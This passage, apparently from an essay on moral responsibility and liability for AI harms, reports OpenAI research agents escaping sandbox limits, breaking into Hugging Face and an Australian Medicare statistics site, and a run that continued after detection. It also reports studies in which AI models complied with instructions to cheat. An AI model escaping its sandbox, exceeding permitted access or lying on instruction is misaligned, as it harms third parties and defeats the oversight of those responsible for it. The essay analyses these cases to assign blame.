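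Both descriptions could be accurate. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agents would attack this company in this way. But by the end of June, people at OpenAI knew that agents were getting around their sandbox limits, and an agent that reaches the internet can harm many organisations. By Thompson's standard, they should have expected this kind of incident, so someone at OpenAI is probably to blame.

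It is harder to tell who was responsible. The on-call staff knew about the message board in June, but they may not have known how far the agents could get. The leaders could have cancelled all the tests, but according to OpenAI they did not understand what was happening. This resembles the earlier case of a dispatcher who knows about a fault that only the directors can fix, although the on-call staff could at least have recommended stopping the tests. Outsiders also can't identify the people who made these decisions, which Veluwenkamp calls an epistemic responsibility gap. Wijk and colleagues don't close this gap, because they investigated the agents' behaviour rather than the managers' choices.

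OpenAI has answered for the incident, but Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 20 July, it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved. It announced this publicly on 21 July and published its technical report in August.

California also disputes how fully OpenAI has answered, alleging that the company had made 27 losses of control public but had admitted more than 80 to investigators, according to IBTimes UK. Not all of these were successful attacks. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and complained that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. That complaint may be fair,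 but it weakens a plea of ignorance, because OpenAI had reason to expect the problem if the whole industry had identified it before July.

Nobody has yet had to pay. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, asking for a court order against further unauthorised access but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit, and Hugging Face is not a party to it. California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

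If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500 per violation). OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its models' past behaviour. A court might count violations differently, and orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost it much more. Still, the size of a penalty may be a very poor measure of how much power a company had.

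California's complaint also describes a later escape, on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is true, people could have stopped the run at any time in those two hours. They would also find it much harder than in July to argue that they could not have foreseen an escape.

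### The Medicare portal

Another incident might never have come to light if OpenAI had not looked for it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get private data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the breach to early on 19 June, Australian time. The agent retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

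OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by keeping the agent off the internet. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, could have prevented it by taking the old site offline, which it did in September on the day it confirmed the flaw. Neither organisation seems to have noticed the break-in when it happened. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that.

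This is the closest real counterpart to the insulin case, since people had the power to prevent a harm but did not know it was coming. Whether their ignorance is an excuse depends on what OpenAI should have learned from the warning signs in May. Escaping onto the internet is different from forcing a way into a website with permission to browse, but in both cases the agent keeps going after meeting a barrier, so people who knew about the escapes perhaps should have expected something like the break-in. If they had no reason to expect it, there may be a responsibility gap, at least in the view of people who think such a break-in calls for blame.

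The delay in telling Australia is a separate outcome and is easier to judge, because OpenAI knew about the break-in by 12 August at the latest and could have reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He accepted that its response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

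Kwon answered for both the break-in and the delay but admitted fault only for the delay, which fits Kiener's distinction between answerability and blame.

Some of the delay happened on Australia's side, after OpenAI had shared what it knew. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

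OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation is little evidence that the company acted lawfully, since the police have not made a finding either way. Prosecution would also be difficult because hacking offences usually require a person who intended to gain unauthorised access.

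In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. Such a duty would give information to people who already have the power to act, such as the staff who can take a website offline. HeadTopics says companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, so Australia may punish companies less in return for fuller answers.

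The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would not require anyone to have intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. Like Naumov and Tao's definition of responsibility, such an offence would concern what the company could have stopped. Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery, but a company has a defence if it had adequate procedures. If the new offence included a similar defence, courts would still have to decide how much checking is enough.

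### Moral crumple zones

Sometimes a person with little control takes most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

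One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed, so the operators thought the valve was shut and made the problem worse. They could have closed another valve in the same line, but the design of the panel hid the reason to do so. People who blamed only the operators overlooked the designers, who could have installed a better indicator.

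The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car raises the same issue. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake, but she was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking system whenever Uber's software was driving.

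Vasquez does not fit Elish's description perfectly, because she had individual power to prevent the death by braking, and she knew that watching the road was her job. The Safety Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it gave her distraction as the probable cause. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to lose concentration, which might excuse a moment's inattention but is a much weaker excuse for watching a phone.

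But Uber had more power than Vasquez. She could affect only the car she was in, while Uber's managers could have kept the emergency brakes switched on in every test car or brought back the second operator they had removed a few months earlier. The Safety Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing causes, and also criticised Arizona's oversight of the tests.

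Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminally charging Uber, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so it may have paid a substantial amount without any court deciding whether it was at fault.

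Vasquez probably deserved some blame, but it seems unfair that she alone was criminally punished when others had more power and perhaps as much reason to expect a crash. This doesn't refute the symmetry claim, but it shows why we should not infer who had power from who was punished, since that would imply that a test driver had more power over Uber's cars than Uber did.

OpenAI's on-call staff could end up in a similar position. They advised on 27 June that the tests need not stop, so they would be convenient to blame. But someone also decided to run the tests with safeguards off, and someone decided to resume them on 7 July, after agents had taken over a server. Blaming only the on-call staff would ignore people who had better information and more authority and could have prevented the break-in.

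### Liability without an answer about control

Courts can make someone pay for a harm without deciding how much control anyone had over the AI system. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Constantin reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology cites this law against OpenAI.

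AB 316 rules out only one defence, and it doesn't make anyone liable automatically. Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether other people were at fault. If the villagers sued the haulage firm under California law, the manager could not defend the firm by saying that the agent chose the routes by itself, but he could say that nobody in his position would have expected the agent to stop serving a clinic.

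The law therefore shifts the argument from the machine's autonomy to what the human knew. This seems right when someone could switch the agent off, since the agent's autonomy did not take that ability away. It would be harsher on a user who could not stop the system, but she could still argue that she did not cause the harm or that someone else was at fault.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further because it does not require fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable when a defect causes death, injury or certain other kinds of damage. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. Victims must normally prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But if the technology makes the defect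 or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates that are still within its control. The directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, even if the manufacturer cannot predict how the product will behave. This is closer to power as an ability than to the detailed control Matthias had in mind. His lift maker might say that the lift learned its faulty behaviour after the sale, but this would be a poor defence if the maker could have sent out a correction.

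The directive would not cover everything in these cases, because only individuals can claim compensation under it, not companies like Hugging Face, and because OpenAI never put its research model on the market. In the insulin case, a patient would have to show that the scheduling agent was defective. If she succeeded, the vendor would normally pay as the manufacturer, even though the manager had the switch. That may be sensible, since the vendor can buy insurance and spread the cost across its customers. But a judgment against the vendor would not mean that the manager had been powerless.

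The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. Victims would still have had to show that someone breached a duty of care, but courts could then have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Fault-based claims therefore still depend mostly on national law. The revised Product Liability Directive helps only victims who can claim compensation from a manufacturer for a defect.

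### Delegating a lie

Nobody at OpenAI or Uber seems to have wanted the harm their machine caused. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025) studied people who stood to gain when a machine did something wrong. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, and many of the experiments used a die-roll test of honesty. Participants see a series of die rolls and report the numbers. Higher reports earn more money, so a person who rolls a two can earn extra by reporting a six.

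Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** They specified what the machine should report for each number on the die.
- **Training data:** They chose which examples of earlier reports the machine would learn from, and some sets of examples were more honest than others.
- **Goals:** They set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

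About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write rules and between 12% and 16% when they could set a goal. People therefore cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. The pattern was similar whether participants had to delegate or could choose whether to.

The people who set goals gave up control over the individual reports but still influenced the result. Anyone who turned the dial towards profit could have turned it towards accuracy instead. They also had good reason to expect false reports, because misreporting was the only way to earn more from a given set of rolls. They therefore met both the control and knowledge conditions, and the machine's role did not excuse them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call them indirectly to blame, and rightly so.

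The evidence gives some support to the worry that people will use machines as a loophole. Even if the loophole does not exist, many people behave as though a vague instruction makes cheating more acceptable. The experiments do not establish exactly why. Participants may have felt less responsible, but some may have assumed they were allowed to use the profit setting because the experimenters offered it. The sums were small, so the percentages may not apply to managers who could lose their jobs or hurt someone.

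Köbis and colleagues also asked participants to write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or an AI model. Participants did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from the humans. But the models were far more likely to comply when told to cheat as much as possible, whereas human agents often refused, even though refusing could cost them money. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

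A human agent can prevent a lie by refusing to tell it. If a delegator replaces her with a machine that obeys, one fewer person can stop the lie, so the delegator gains power. In the haulage firm, a driver who knew the clinic might have refused to drive past it. If the firm replaced its drivers with vans that followed every route the agent planned, the manager would have more power over the clinic's supply, and the villagers would lose someone who might have objected.
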